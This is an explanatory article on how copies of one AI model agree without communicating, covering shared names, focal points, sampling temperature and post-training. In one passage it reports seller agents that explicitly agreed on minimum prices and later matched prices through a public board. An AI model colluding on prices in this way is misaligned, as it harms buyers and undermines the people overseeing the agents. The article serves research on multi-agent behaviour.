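# Coordination without communication among identical AI agents: shared names, simultaneous defection and the prisoner's dilemma

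## Identical agents, the games they play and what counts as communication

Game theory is the study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose. Its players are usually people or firms, each with a separate mind and past, but AI agents need not be separate in this way. An agent, here, is a large language model (the kind of system behind Claude or ChatGPT) that a developer has connected to tools so that it can act as well as write. A developer can start thirty agents on one model about as easily as one. This section is about what happens when the players in a game are copies of one model.

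*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (13 August 2026), a report by the AI company Anthropic, describes copies of its Claude models that chose identical names for their work, and copies that all defected (stopped cooperating) at the same time in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents in the prisoner's dilemma could send each other messages, so their joint defection is not evidence of coordination without communication.

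Running many agents together is now a product feature. The 9 October entry in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) lists a beta function that lets one agent write a program to run many others in phases and combine their results.

### What copies share and where they differ

Copies of a model share their weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that turn an input into an output. They often share a prompt too, because whoever started them sent each the same instructions. Each copy has its own context, which consists of its instructions, its history and whatever it has read so far. Two copies that start from the same prompt have identical contexts at first, but their contexts diverge as each reads different files and its own earlier output.

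Anthropic writes that context, model and scaffolding (the surrounding program that runs the tools and feeds back the results) are all that differentiates one agent from another. That list leaves out chance. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary between runs, set out where chance comes in. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score *z* for every token it knows, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

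*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The software then draws one token at random with those probabilities. A low temperature *T* concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it more evenly across the tokens.

Their worked example is a customer-support agent with four possible next steps, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. If two copies face this choice and draw separately, they match when both draw the same step, such as looking up the order or escalating. The chance of a match is therefore the sum of the four squared probabilities. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, call this chance the agreement rate. It is shown in the last column below.

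| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask a question | Deny request | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 0.47 |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 0.32 |

The two copies don't communicate here, and neither draw affects the other. They are like two people in separate rooms rolling dice that are loaded the same way. With four options, their draws would match a quarter of the time if every option were equally likely, and more often if some were likelier than others. So copies that favor the same options can agree more often than chance without any contact or reasoning about each other.

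At temperature 0 the software skips the draw and takes the top-scoring token every time. Copies with the same context should then write identical text, but in practice they don't always. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), asked one model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The cause was the load on the server. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order can give a very slightly different sum, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) gives the same explanation. When Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical.

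This matters less for short answers than one might expect from the figure of 80. All 1,000 texts were the same for the first 102 tokens, and 992 of them also had the same 103rd token. A file name or a one-word move in a game is only a few tokens long. But if the agent reasons at length before it answers, a small difference has many chances to arise. Once two copies have written different tokens, those tokens become part of their contexts and can lead them to different actions.

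Users cannot always choose the temperature, either. Anthropic warns that requests that set it can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from October 2026. Experimenters using such a model cannot rely on temperature to control how much its answers vary.

### Three kinds of contact

"Without communication" can mean at least two things, and much of the confusion on this subject comes from sliding between them.

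*No contact* is the strict sense of "without communication", in which each agent chooses without having seen anything that another agent did or wrote. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a large set of games this way. Two or more copies of a model played a single round at the same time, with separate contexts and separate random seeds, no history to learn from and no channel to negotiate through. The researchers did tell each copy that its counterparts were running the same model. This does not count as contact, because the information came from the experimenters and included nothing about what any counterpart was about to do.

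*Sight of past choices* is weaker. The agents exchange no messages, but each can see what the others chose before. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) includes a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma called "silent", in which the prompt states that the players cannot communicate in any way but also lists what both did in earlier rounds. With this list, an agent can copy the other player, punish it, or make a move partly so that the other will notice.

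In Anthropic's pricing experiment, between three and eight agents sold goods in competition, all with the same wholesale cost and each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When every direct channel was removed, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by using a public board that listed them. One could fairly call that collusion without messages, though the sellers were still in contact through the board, where each could see what the others were charging.

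*Messages* are the third possibility. In the "open" version of the game that Tirapongprasert and colleagues ran, each agent chooses its action for the round, then writes one sentence that its opponent reads before choosing in the next round. Economists call this cheap talk because the messages don't directly change the payoffs and aren't binding, so an agent can promise cooperation and then defect. The agents also see past choices, so any effect of the messages is in addition to what they learn from those choices.

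These labels fit particular choices better than whole experiments. If thirty agents share a forum but all start at once and make their first decisions before anyone has posted, those decisions involve no contact. If another agent starts ten minutes later and reads the posts before deciding, its decision does involve contact. Similarly, only the opening move of a "silent" repeated game is a no-contact choice.

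### Agreement that happens and agreement that agents aim at

Suppose two copies each name a city and both write "Paris". They may share a tendency to pick Paris, or each may have wanted to match the other and worked out that Paris was the most likely match. Both explanations lead to the same outcome, so counting matches cannot distinguish between them.

Ballestero and colleagues separate default similarity from coordination by changing the reward while keeping the question the same. In one version, the model just names any city in the world. In another, it is told that a second language model is answering too, and that it earns a reward only if both give the same name. In a third, it earns the reward only if the names differ. Agreement in the plain version is default similarity, which the paper calls "primary algorithmic monoculture". The change from that baseline in the other versions shows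 what the agents are aiming for. If copies agreed 60% of the time both without a reward and with a reward for matching, the reward would have had no effect, and it would be wrong to credit them with coordinating.

The two versions with a reward also included an instruction to think thoroughly, which the plain version lacked. The researchers reran the plain version with that instruction added, and their results held.

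### The games

Three small games are enough for most of what follows. In each table, one player picks the row and the other picks the column at the same time. The first number is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

In a coordination game the players gain by choosing the same option:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

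In a divergence game, which some authors call anti-coordination, they gain by choosing different ones:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Row plays B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

And in the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs that Tirapongprasert and colleagues use:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

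In the prisoner's dilemma, if the column player cooperates, the row player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore the row player's *dominant* action, meaning that it is better whatever the other player does. The same is true for the column player, so two players who follow this reasoning get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The coordination and divergence games have no dominant action, because the best choice depends on what the other player does.

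A *Nash equilibrium* is an outcome in which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* puts it, "nobody would have benefited by unilaterally choosing a different move". Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switched alone would drop from 1 to 0, but mutual cooperation isn't, since switching alone would raise a player's payoff from 3 to 5. The coordination game has two equilibria, one with both players choosing A and one with both choosing B. The divergence game also has two, in which one player chooses A and the other chooses B.

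The players of a coordination game must still choose between A and B. The payoffs give them no reason to prefer either, because swapping the names leaves the table unchanged. A player who ignores the names can only pick at random with equal chances. If both players do so, that is also a Nash equilibrium (a "mixed" one, because the players randomise), and in the two-option games each player gets one half on average. With *n* options, the average is 1/*n* in a coordination game and (*n* − 1)/*n* in a divergence game, so in theory divergence is easier when there are more than two options.

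Copies of one model are different because they do respond to names. Ballestero and colleagues show that in a coordination game with these payoffs, each player's expected payoff equals the agreement rate, and in a divergence game it equals one minus the agreement rate. The four-option support agent had an agreement rate of 0.47 at temperature 1. If two copies with that distribution played a coordination game, each would expect 0.47, well above the 0.25 from choosing evenly at random. In a divergence game each would expect 0.53, well below the 0.75 from choosing evenly at random. Two fully deterministic copies with the same input always match, so they get the best possible payoff in the coordination game and the worst possible in the divergence game.

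In the prisoner's dilemma, such a pair can only score 3 each or 1 each, never 5 and 0. It is much harder to say whether an agent that knows this should cooperate. The dominance argument compares the row player's two actions while holding the other player's action fixed, and it is not obvious that this is legitimate when both players are running the same computation.

### Playing more than once

In a *repeated game*, the same players face the same payoffs in every round and normally see each round's result before playing the next. The prisoner's dilemma began in this form. In early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its inventors, Flood and Dresher, persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row.

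Repetition matters because it lets a player base its next move on the other's last one. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good, and that every round has a 70% chance of being followed by another, which is what Tirapongprasert and colleagues told their agents. From any given round, the players can expect about 3.33 rounds, counting the current one. Cooperating throughout earns 3 × 3.33, or 10. Defecting now earns 5 at once and then 1 in each of the remaining 2.33 rounds, about 7.3 in total. Neither player gains by defecting first, so cooperation is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, though it isn't one in a single round. With these payoffs, this holds as long as the chance of another round is at least one half. Constant defection by both players is also an equilibrium, and the payoffs don't determine which of the two a pair of players will reach.

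## Why copies of one model pick the same name

Separate copies of a model match more often when the model strongly favors particular answers. For some everyday choices, such as naming a piece of work, it can favor one answer very strongly.

### Anthropic's naming cases

Anthropic asked swarms of agents to build a browser-based text fantasy game. In an early version of the experiment, 30 agents on the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them created a git branch called "mvp-game-loop". (Git is software that tracks changes to code, and a branch is a separate line of work that the programmer names.) "MVP" stands for minimum viable product, the simplest version that works, and a game loop is the cycle that reads the player's input and updates the game. The name is a sensible description of what to build first, but "core-engine" or "first-playable" would be too.

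In a "writer's workshop", agents wrote short fiction and critiqued each other's work, with no guidance on what to write about. Multiple agents in multiple runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic also told a swarm of agents to work together and each create something impressive. Over half of them built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images by following rays of light, or a self-hosting compiler, which can compile its own code.

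All of these agents had some way to reach each other. The game builders had a forum and a shared code repository, the writers read one another's stories, and Anthropic says the agents in the last swarm could communicate. But the game builders may not have read anything on the forum before naming their branches. Thirty agents that start together find an empty forum, and programmers usually create a branch early, so most of the 18 probably chose the name without contact. Anthropic doesn't say whether it checked this. The story title is better evidence in one way, because it came up in separate runs, and agents in one run presumably couldn't read stories from another. The ray tracers and compilers are weaker evidence, since an agent may have decided to write a compiler after reading that others were writing one.

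Anthropic doesn't give the number of runs for any of these cases or say how many writers used the title. It also reports no controls, such as giving the same task to a mix of models or to human programmers. It picked these examples to illustrate a tendency, so they may be more striking than usual. It expects agents "in the wild" to vary more, because their backgrounds and therefore their contexts will differ, and because they presumably won't all be Claudes. It still expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

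### Putting a number on it

The agreement rate, as before, is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the possible answers. If *p*ᵣ is the probability of answer *r*:

*A* = Σᵣ *p*ᵣ²

Outsiders usually can't see these probabilities, so they ask the model the same question *N* times and count. If answer *r* comes up *m*ᵣ times, the estimate is

*Â* = Σᵣ *m*ᵣ(*m*ᵣ − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

which is the share of all pairs of answers that match. Subtracting the ones keeps an answer from being paired with itself. For two different models, with probabilities *p*ᵣ and *q*ᵣ, the agreement rate is Σᵣ *p*ᵣ*q*ᵣ.

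With 18 matching names among 30 agents, the estimate is at least (18 × 17)/(30 × 29), or about 0.35. It's a minimum because Anthropic doesn't say what the other 12 agents called their branches. If all 12 had chosen the same second name, the figure would be 0.50. A hundred equally likely names would give 0.01, and only about three would give 0.35. The estimate comes from one run that Anthropic singled out, so the typical rate for branch names could be a good deal lower.

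### Agreement with nothing to gain

Ballestero and colleagues used large samples and a human comparison, both of which the naming cases lack. They put 12 open questions to 16 models, asking for things such as a city, a color, a disease, a professional athlete and a positive number. Each model answered each question 50 times in each of three arms (the plain question, the reward for matching and the reward for differing), for a total of 28,800 answers. Every query was a fresh call with no shared memory, so the copies had no contact. They also recruited 301 people in the United States, assigned each to one arm, and had them answer all 12 questions. Before counting matches, they merged spelling variants, plurals and alternative names for the same thing.

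In the plain arm, which measures default similarity, copies of the same model agreed 58% of the time on average, and people agreed 14% of the time. (Agreement rose when the prompt rewarded matching and fell when it rewarded differing.) The models varied a lot:

| Plain question | Agreement rate | Different answers among 50 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.14 | 18.6 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 0.28 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.37 | 6.8 |
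| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.61 | 4.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.89 | 1.6 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.92 | 1.4 |

These are averages over the 12 questions, for the lowest and highest of the 16 models and some in between. Even DeepSeek-8B, whose answers varied most, gave matching answers twice as often as people did. Claude 4 Sonnet usually gave the same answer all 50 times, or two different answers at most.

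The average across all pairs of models was 36%, well below the figure for copies but more than twice the figure for humans. Something besides shared weights must therefore be making the answers alike.

The 58% figure may be too high for agents that reason before they act. When the researchers reran the plain question and told the models to think thoroughly, agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45% on the 14 models still available. Longer reasoning may make the answers more random, though the experiment doesn't test that.

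### How much is due to temperature

Low temperature is the easiest explanation to test, because an experimenter can change the temperature and nothing else. Ballestero and colleagues tested ten models at the lowest and highest temperatures each allowed. Copies agreed more at the lowest setting than at the highest.

But temperature doesn't explain most of the agreement. In the main experiment, eight models ran at a default temperature of 1 and eight at 0.5. If temperature were the main influence, the models at 0.5 should have agreed more. Averaging the paper's figures for each group gives 0.50 for the models at 0.5 and 0.66 for the models at 1. The groups differ in other ways (most of the large commercial models ran at 1), so this isn't evidence that a higher temperature raises agreement, but it does suggest that other differences between models matter more.

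A model's scores can be too lopsided for temperature to even out. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models that were supposed to choose evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts, the gap in scores was more than 14. When scores are converted to probabilities, a gap of 14 makes the leading option about 1.2 million times as likely as its rival at temperature 1, and still about 1,100 times as likely at temperature 2.

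Many services also discard the least likely tokens before the draw, a step known as top-p or nucleus sampling. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, separated the effect of this step from that of the model itself. Ansari asked open-weight models for a random integer and, instead of sampling, computed the probability of every answer from the model's scores. Ansari then measured the share of probability that would have to move to make all the answers equally likely. With integers from 1 to 30, discarding the least likely 5% or so typically changed a distribution by only 0.035 on this scale. Training often had an effect more than ten times as large.

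### What training does to the answers

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. The resulting base model can continue a text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. This usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by preference optimisation, which makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that raters preferred. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results.

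Ansari compared the base and post-trained versions of 15 models. In every case, the post-trained version spread its probability less evenly. Gemma-3-4b changed the most. Its base version spread its probability fairly evenly over the integers from 1 to 30, while its post-trained version put a probability of 0.9996 on 17. Two copies of the post-trained version would agree more than 99.9% of the time. Two copies of the base version of OLMo-2-7B, the most even model in the set, would agree about one time in thirty, which is close to the rate for uniformly random choices. The base versions got a different prompt, with two worked examples, because they can't follow a bare instruction. The prompt could explain part of the change, but probably not a change this large.

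In an earlier experiment, reported in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked the Llama 3.1 base model and four post-trained versions of it for a random integer from 0 to 10. All four post-trained versions chose 7 much more often than the base model did. But 7 was the base model's most common answer too, so the preference may have started in pretraining and grown stronger in post-training.

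In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that fine-tuning generally reveals and strengthens favorites that a model already has. They fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 base model on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors that taught it the format but didn't cover the topics tested later, such as time or doubt. The model still favored one image for four of the five topics. They then added a single metaphor for each topic. When it used the model's existing favorite, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the answers. When it used the model's sixth favorite, that image appeared in 1% to 12%. When they added an implausible metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not adopt it and wrote that time is a river in 48% of its answers.

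Post-training can still create a favorite. In the same experiments, the implausible image for time took hold once the training data contained five to seven copies of it. Ansari found that the base model's favorite number didn't reliably predict the post-trained model's. Qwen3-1.7B, for instance, favored 17 before post-training and gave 15 with a probability of 0.993 after it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock pattern in one open model's stories, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. "The Cartographer's Last Commission" could have a similar origin, but outsiders can't check because Claude's training data isn't public.

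Post-training seems able to strengthen a model's existing preferences and to add new ones, though it may add new ones only when the training data repeats them enough. Researchers disagree about which stage of post-training has the largest effect. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved the variety of answers and preference optimisation reduced it. But Fortier and colleagues found that answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning.

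The training data may explain the disagreement. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much answers from versions of one open model, Olmo 3, varied in meaning at each stage of post-training. The figures below show the change in variety as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
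|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training with different data. Think lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, where its examples came from only two other models. Instruct learned from a broader set and lost more in the preference stage. The comparison is flawed because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model instead of the base model. But RL-Zero, which skipped the first two stages, kept nearly all its variety, so it is hard to blame pretraining alone.

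*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that raters tend to prefer answers to which a base model already assigns a higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. This could explain why preference optimisation would narrow the answers, since a model trained on those ratings is pushed toward the conventional one. The paper also found that supervised fine-tuning doesn't always reduce variety. Depending on the model and the data, a fine-tuned model's output can be more varied than the text it was meant to imitate.

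### Why models from different makers agree

Post-training by one developer can explain why copies of its model pick the same name, but not why models from other companies pick it too. The usual explanation is that the companies train on much the same text, which may well be right, but the best-known studies of the subject don't test it.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sent 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each. They scored pairs of answers for similarity in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from the same model averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases, even at temperature 1. Averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data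 or training on other models' output as possible causes, but say the actual causes remain unclear because companies keep their training details secret.

The similarity scores are also weaker evidence of convergence than they seem. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request will share a topic and a style. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, still scored above 0.8. Jiang's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real.

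Counting ideas is more useful than scoring similarity for the question of matching names. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models. Among the 617 answers that committed to one metaphor, 85% used a river, so two of these answers drawn at random would both use a river about 72% of the time. These figures alone don't establish that the models are less varied than people, who have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Neither study has a human sample to show how often people would do so today.

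In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and seven models, each from a different maker. One test asks for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a fork. On a scale where 0 means identical, the average distance between two people's answers was 0.74, compared with 0.46 between two models' answers. The gap between people and models shrank but remained when the researchers compared only one-word answers, so a shared writing style can't be the whole explanation. Telling the models to be as original and bold as possible raised their distance to 0.58.

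This shows that models from different makers are more alike than people are, at least on these tests, but it doesn't explain why. The researchers also compared five Llama models with the set from different makers, and found almost the same average distance in both (0.441 and 0.445). With so few Llama models, the test had almost no chance of detecting a difference, so the result is weak evidence that a maker's own data and methods matter little.

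Models from different companies may also be growing more alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the same unusual-uses test, the average distance between models from different companies fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the requests that Jiang and colleagues had used, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. Shared text could produce this trend, but so could common training methods or distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output. Patel and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish between these causes. Doing so would require training otherwise identical models on different text, which none of these studies did.

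### Different contexts

Ballestero and colleagues also ran a small test of whether copies agree less when their contexts vary more. They told models to answer as one of 50 personas, based on the gender, age, occupation, ethnicity and education of people in their human sample. The models' agreement rates moved closer to the human ones, but a clear gap remained. The test may understate how much copies at work would differ, because a persona is only a few lines of text, while an agent that has spent a day working on one company's code has a far more distinctive context.

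## Matching on purpose without messages

Copies that already favor the same answers have an advantage in a coordination game. They may also be able to match more often by changing their answers when they know that matching earns a reward. Economists studied how people do this long before language models existed.

### Focal points

Suppose two people have to meet in New York City but haven't agreed on a time or place and can't contact each other. The economist Thomas Schelling made this problem famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In the American Economic Association's account, the answer is to wait under the clock in Grand Central Station at noon and hope the other person has the same idea. Any other place would work as well if both chose it, but Grand Central stands out. Schelling called an option like this a *focal point*.

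In a simpler case, two players each choose heads or tails and win if their choices match. Random guesses would match half the time, but people do much better by choosing heads, as Ballestero and colleagues note.

This works only if both players see the same labels. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) imagine two strangers who must pull the same one of ten levers to earn 1 point each. With no labels on the levers, they match one time in ten. If one lever pays only 0.9, players who choose among the other nine match one time in nine and expect about 0.11 points, while players who both pull the 0.9 lever are sure of 0.9. The lower-paying lever is the focal point because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest.

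Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, distinguished several ways for people to reach the same option. Suppose two players are each asked to name any positive number. Under *primary salience*, a player might say 7 because it comes to mind, whether or not matching is rewarded. Under *secondary salience*, the player says 7 because it will probably come to the partner's mind. Under *Schelling salience*, the player looks for a rule that singles out one number and that the partner is likely to find too, such as "choose the smallest", which gives 1.

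Primary salience is the human counterpart of default similarity. A switch from 7 to 1 once matching is rewarded would be a sign of something more than default similarity.

### When a match pays

Ballestero and colleagues looked for such switches by asking their 12 open questions with a reward for matching answers. With the reward, agreement rose from 58% to 72% between copies, from 36% to 52% between different models, and from 14% to 31% between people.

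On these figures, the copies led people by 41 points with the reward and 44 without it. But the fairer baseline is the rerun with the instruction to think thoroughly, in which 14 of the models averaged 45%. The same 14 averaged about 73% when matching was rewarded, so by this measure the reward raised the copies' agreement by about 28 points, compared with 17 for people.

The reward also changed which answers the models gave. For six of the questions, the most common answers were:

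| Question | Models, plain | Models, match pays | People, plain | People, match pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive number | 7 (37%) | 1 (79%) | 2 (20%) | 2 (33%) |
| Letter | A (27%) | E (50%) | A (42%) | A (73%) |
| Shape | triangle (38%) | circle (63%) | triangle (33%) | square (49%) |
| City | Tokyo (45%) | Paris (53%) | Paris (14%) | New York (50%) |
| Month | January (23%) | January (51%) | April (12%) | November (36%) |
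| Car maker | Toyota (92%) | Toyota (98%) | Ford (29%) | Ford (47%) |

The number 1 rose from 5.8% of the models' answers to 78.8%, while 7 fell from 37% to 14% and 42 fell from 33% to 5%. The drop in 7 shows that the reward did more than make the models stick to their favorites. E had been the fifth most common letter, but it is the most frequent letter in English text, which gives a player a reason to choose it. These percentages pool all 16 models, though individual models also often changed their most common answer.

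People seem to have looked for rules too. November was probably popular because the survey ran on 24 November, and New York because everyone in the sample lived in the United States.

Trying to match can reduce agreement, because models may abandon an answer they already share. LeBron James made up 68% of the athletes the models named on the plain question but only 37% when matching was rewarded, because many answers moved to Lionel Messi. Three of the 16 models agreed with their own copies less when matching was rewarded: Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 0.89 to 0.79, Claude 3.5 Haiku from 0.71 to 0.66 and Phi-4 from 0.69 to 0.65.

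All three models wrote almost no reasoning on the plain question and thousands of sentences when a match was rewarded. This reasoning may have moved them away from a default that already worked. More reasoning doesn't always lower agreement, because Llama 3.3 also went from no written reasoning to about 2,000 sentences, and its agreement rate rose from 0.68 to 0.81.

### What the models write about their partner

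Ballestero and colleagues also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sort the written reasoning by type of strategy. On the plain question, most texts contained no strategy or just named something that came to mind. When matching was rewarded, in most texts the agent tried to predict its partner's choice or looked for a rule that would single out one answer. The share of texts with such strategic reasoning rose by 68 percentage points, far more than the agreement rate did.

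One reason for the gap is that thinking about a partner often leads a model to its default answer. A model may reason at length that its partner will answer Toyota, but it would probably have answered Toyota anyway. The written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of what produced the answer. Some of the commercial models provide only a summary of their reasoning, and a prompt that describes a partner will probably lead a model to write about the partner whether or not this affects its choice.

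Changing the description of the partner is a more direct test. The main prompt described the partner as "another LLM", while two other versions described it as either an identical copy or another person. Agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points in the copy version and by 0.9 points in the person version, though the smaller rise could be chance.

The models did take in the information. Their reasoning mentioned the right kind of partner, and those that faced a copy wrote more about rules and less about the partner's habits. But they didn't match much more often, even though copies still failed to match more than a quarter of the time and so had room to improve. This is surprising if a model predicts its partner's choice from its own tendencies, because that should work best with a copy.

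In another game, the same information did harm. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had models play Cat and Dog, in which Alice sees one of the two animals and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees a score of 5 because removing the wall takes off 5 points. Or she can signal with a light without losing points, but the two have never agreed on what the light means. The game allows some contact, since Bob sees the light, but the players have to match on its meaning without any.

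As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. When the prompt added that an identical instance was playing Bob, it did so only about 5% of the time and turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the light carried no information. When the animal was a dog, two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall over 95% of the time without this addition and around half the time with it.

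Hayler and colleagues conclude that the models act as though they had a consistent idea of the light's "natural" meaning, when they don't. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception, because it consistently used "on" for cat and so could coordinate with itself.

This game differs from naming a number because the light has no obvious best meaning. "On means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good, and a player can invent a reason for either. Knowing that a copy will think the same way helps only if that way of thinking leads to the same answer each time.

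### Culture, list order and longer reasoning

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues tested more than 20 models on questions with short lists of options. The questions come from experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham that Bardsley and colleagues published in 2010. Each city has 14 questions, and each question has three versions. In "pick", the player chooses an option. In "guess", the player tries to name the option a partner chose. In "coordinate", both players score if they choose the same option. Each model answered each question 90 times, 30 in each of three random orders of the options.

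The study's measure, the *coordination index*, is the estimated agreement rate under another name. Multiplying it by the number of options gives the normalised index, in which 1 is what random choice would produce. With five options, a score of 2 means that 40% of pairs match, and 5 means that they all do. The average scores for people and for two families of models were:

| | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
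|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, people | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Amsterdam, Llama | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Amsterdam, Qwen | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, people | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Nottingham, Llama | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Nottingham, Qwen | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

Each family's row combines two or three large models, such as Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3, so it measures agreement between closely related models, not exact copies. The paper's main comparison pools seven models from three families, and in that comparison people clearly outscore the models on the "guess" and "coordinate" versions in Nottingham. Within these two families, the models score about as well as people. Pooling mixes models that favor different answers, so it probably understates how well copies would do.

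In both cities the models scored much higher than people on "pick", where nobody gains from a match. Going from "pick" to "coordinate" raised people's scores by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, but the models' scores by no more than 0.29. Most of the models' agreement on these questions therefore came from default similarity. Ballestero and colleagues found a larger response to the reward for matching, perhaps because an open question leaves more room to look for a better answer than a list of five options does.

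The models did worst where people shared an obvious favorite. People trying to match on one of five times of the week overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two options. When the options were prizes, people chose money and scored 4.33. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly below the 2.80 they got when picking without trying to match. From the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly picked 2000, but models often picked 1979 because it is the only prime number, a rule that works well for matching a copy but poorly for matching a person.

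Another habit was to take the first option on the list. Two copies that do this will always match if they start from the same prompt, but may not if they receive the options in different orders. If the three orders in the experiment each began with a different option, a model that always chose the first one would match itself in only about a third of pairs.

Longer reasoning didn't clearly help. Aharon and colleagues found no consistent improvement when they ran GPT-oss-120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort. At high effort, the model often wrote elaborate arguments and then chose the first option anyway. In Cat and Dog, Hayler and colleagues found that more effort made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but made some smaller models worse because they more often imagined that they shared a convention with their partner.

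A prompt about culture helped more. For the Nottingham questions, the prompt placed the model in Nottingham and told it to choose what a person from there would like to do or have. The models then chose Saturday night almost every time on the question about times of the week, scoring 4.74 out of 5. Average scores also rose, with the largest gain in Qwen's Amsterdam average on "coordinate", from 1.92 to 2.80.

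The prompt seems to work largely by giving every model the same narrow idea of what to choose. Better reasoning about a partner might explain the gains with the "guess" and "coordinate" versions, which also changed the partner from another model to a local person. But the "pick" version mentions no partner, and there Qwen's score in Amsterdam rose even more, from 1.77 to 2.98.

### Reasoning about a partner or sharing a habit

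*Can LLMs Coordinate?*, an informal matching experiment posted online, drew the objection that its results looked "like shared bias, not mutual reasoning". The reply was that the models' written reasoning showed they understood the task. Similar defaults can't explain why models switch from 7 to 1 when matching is rewarded, so they must be responding to the game. But a model can respond to the game without working out what its partner will do.

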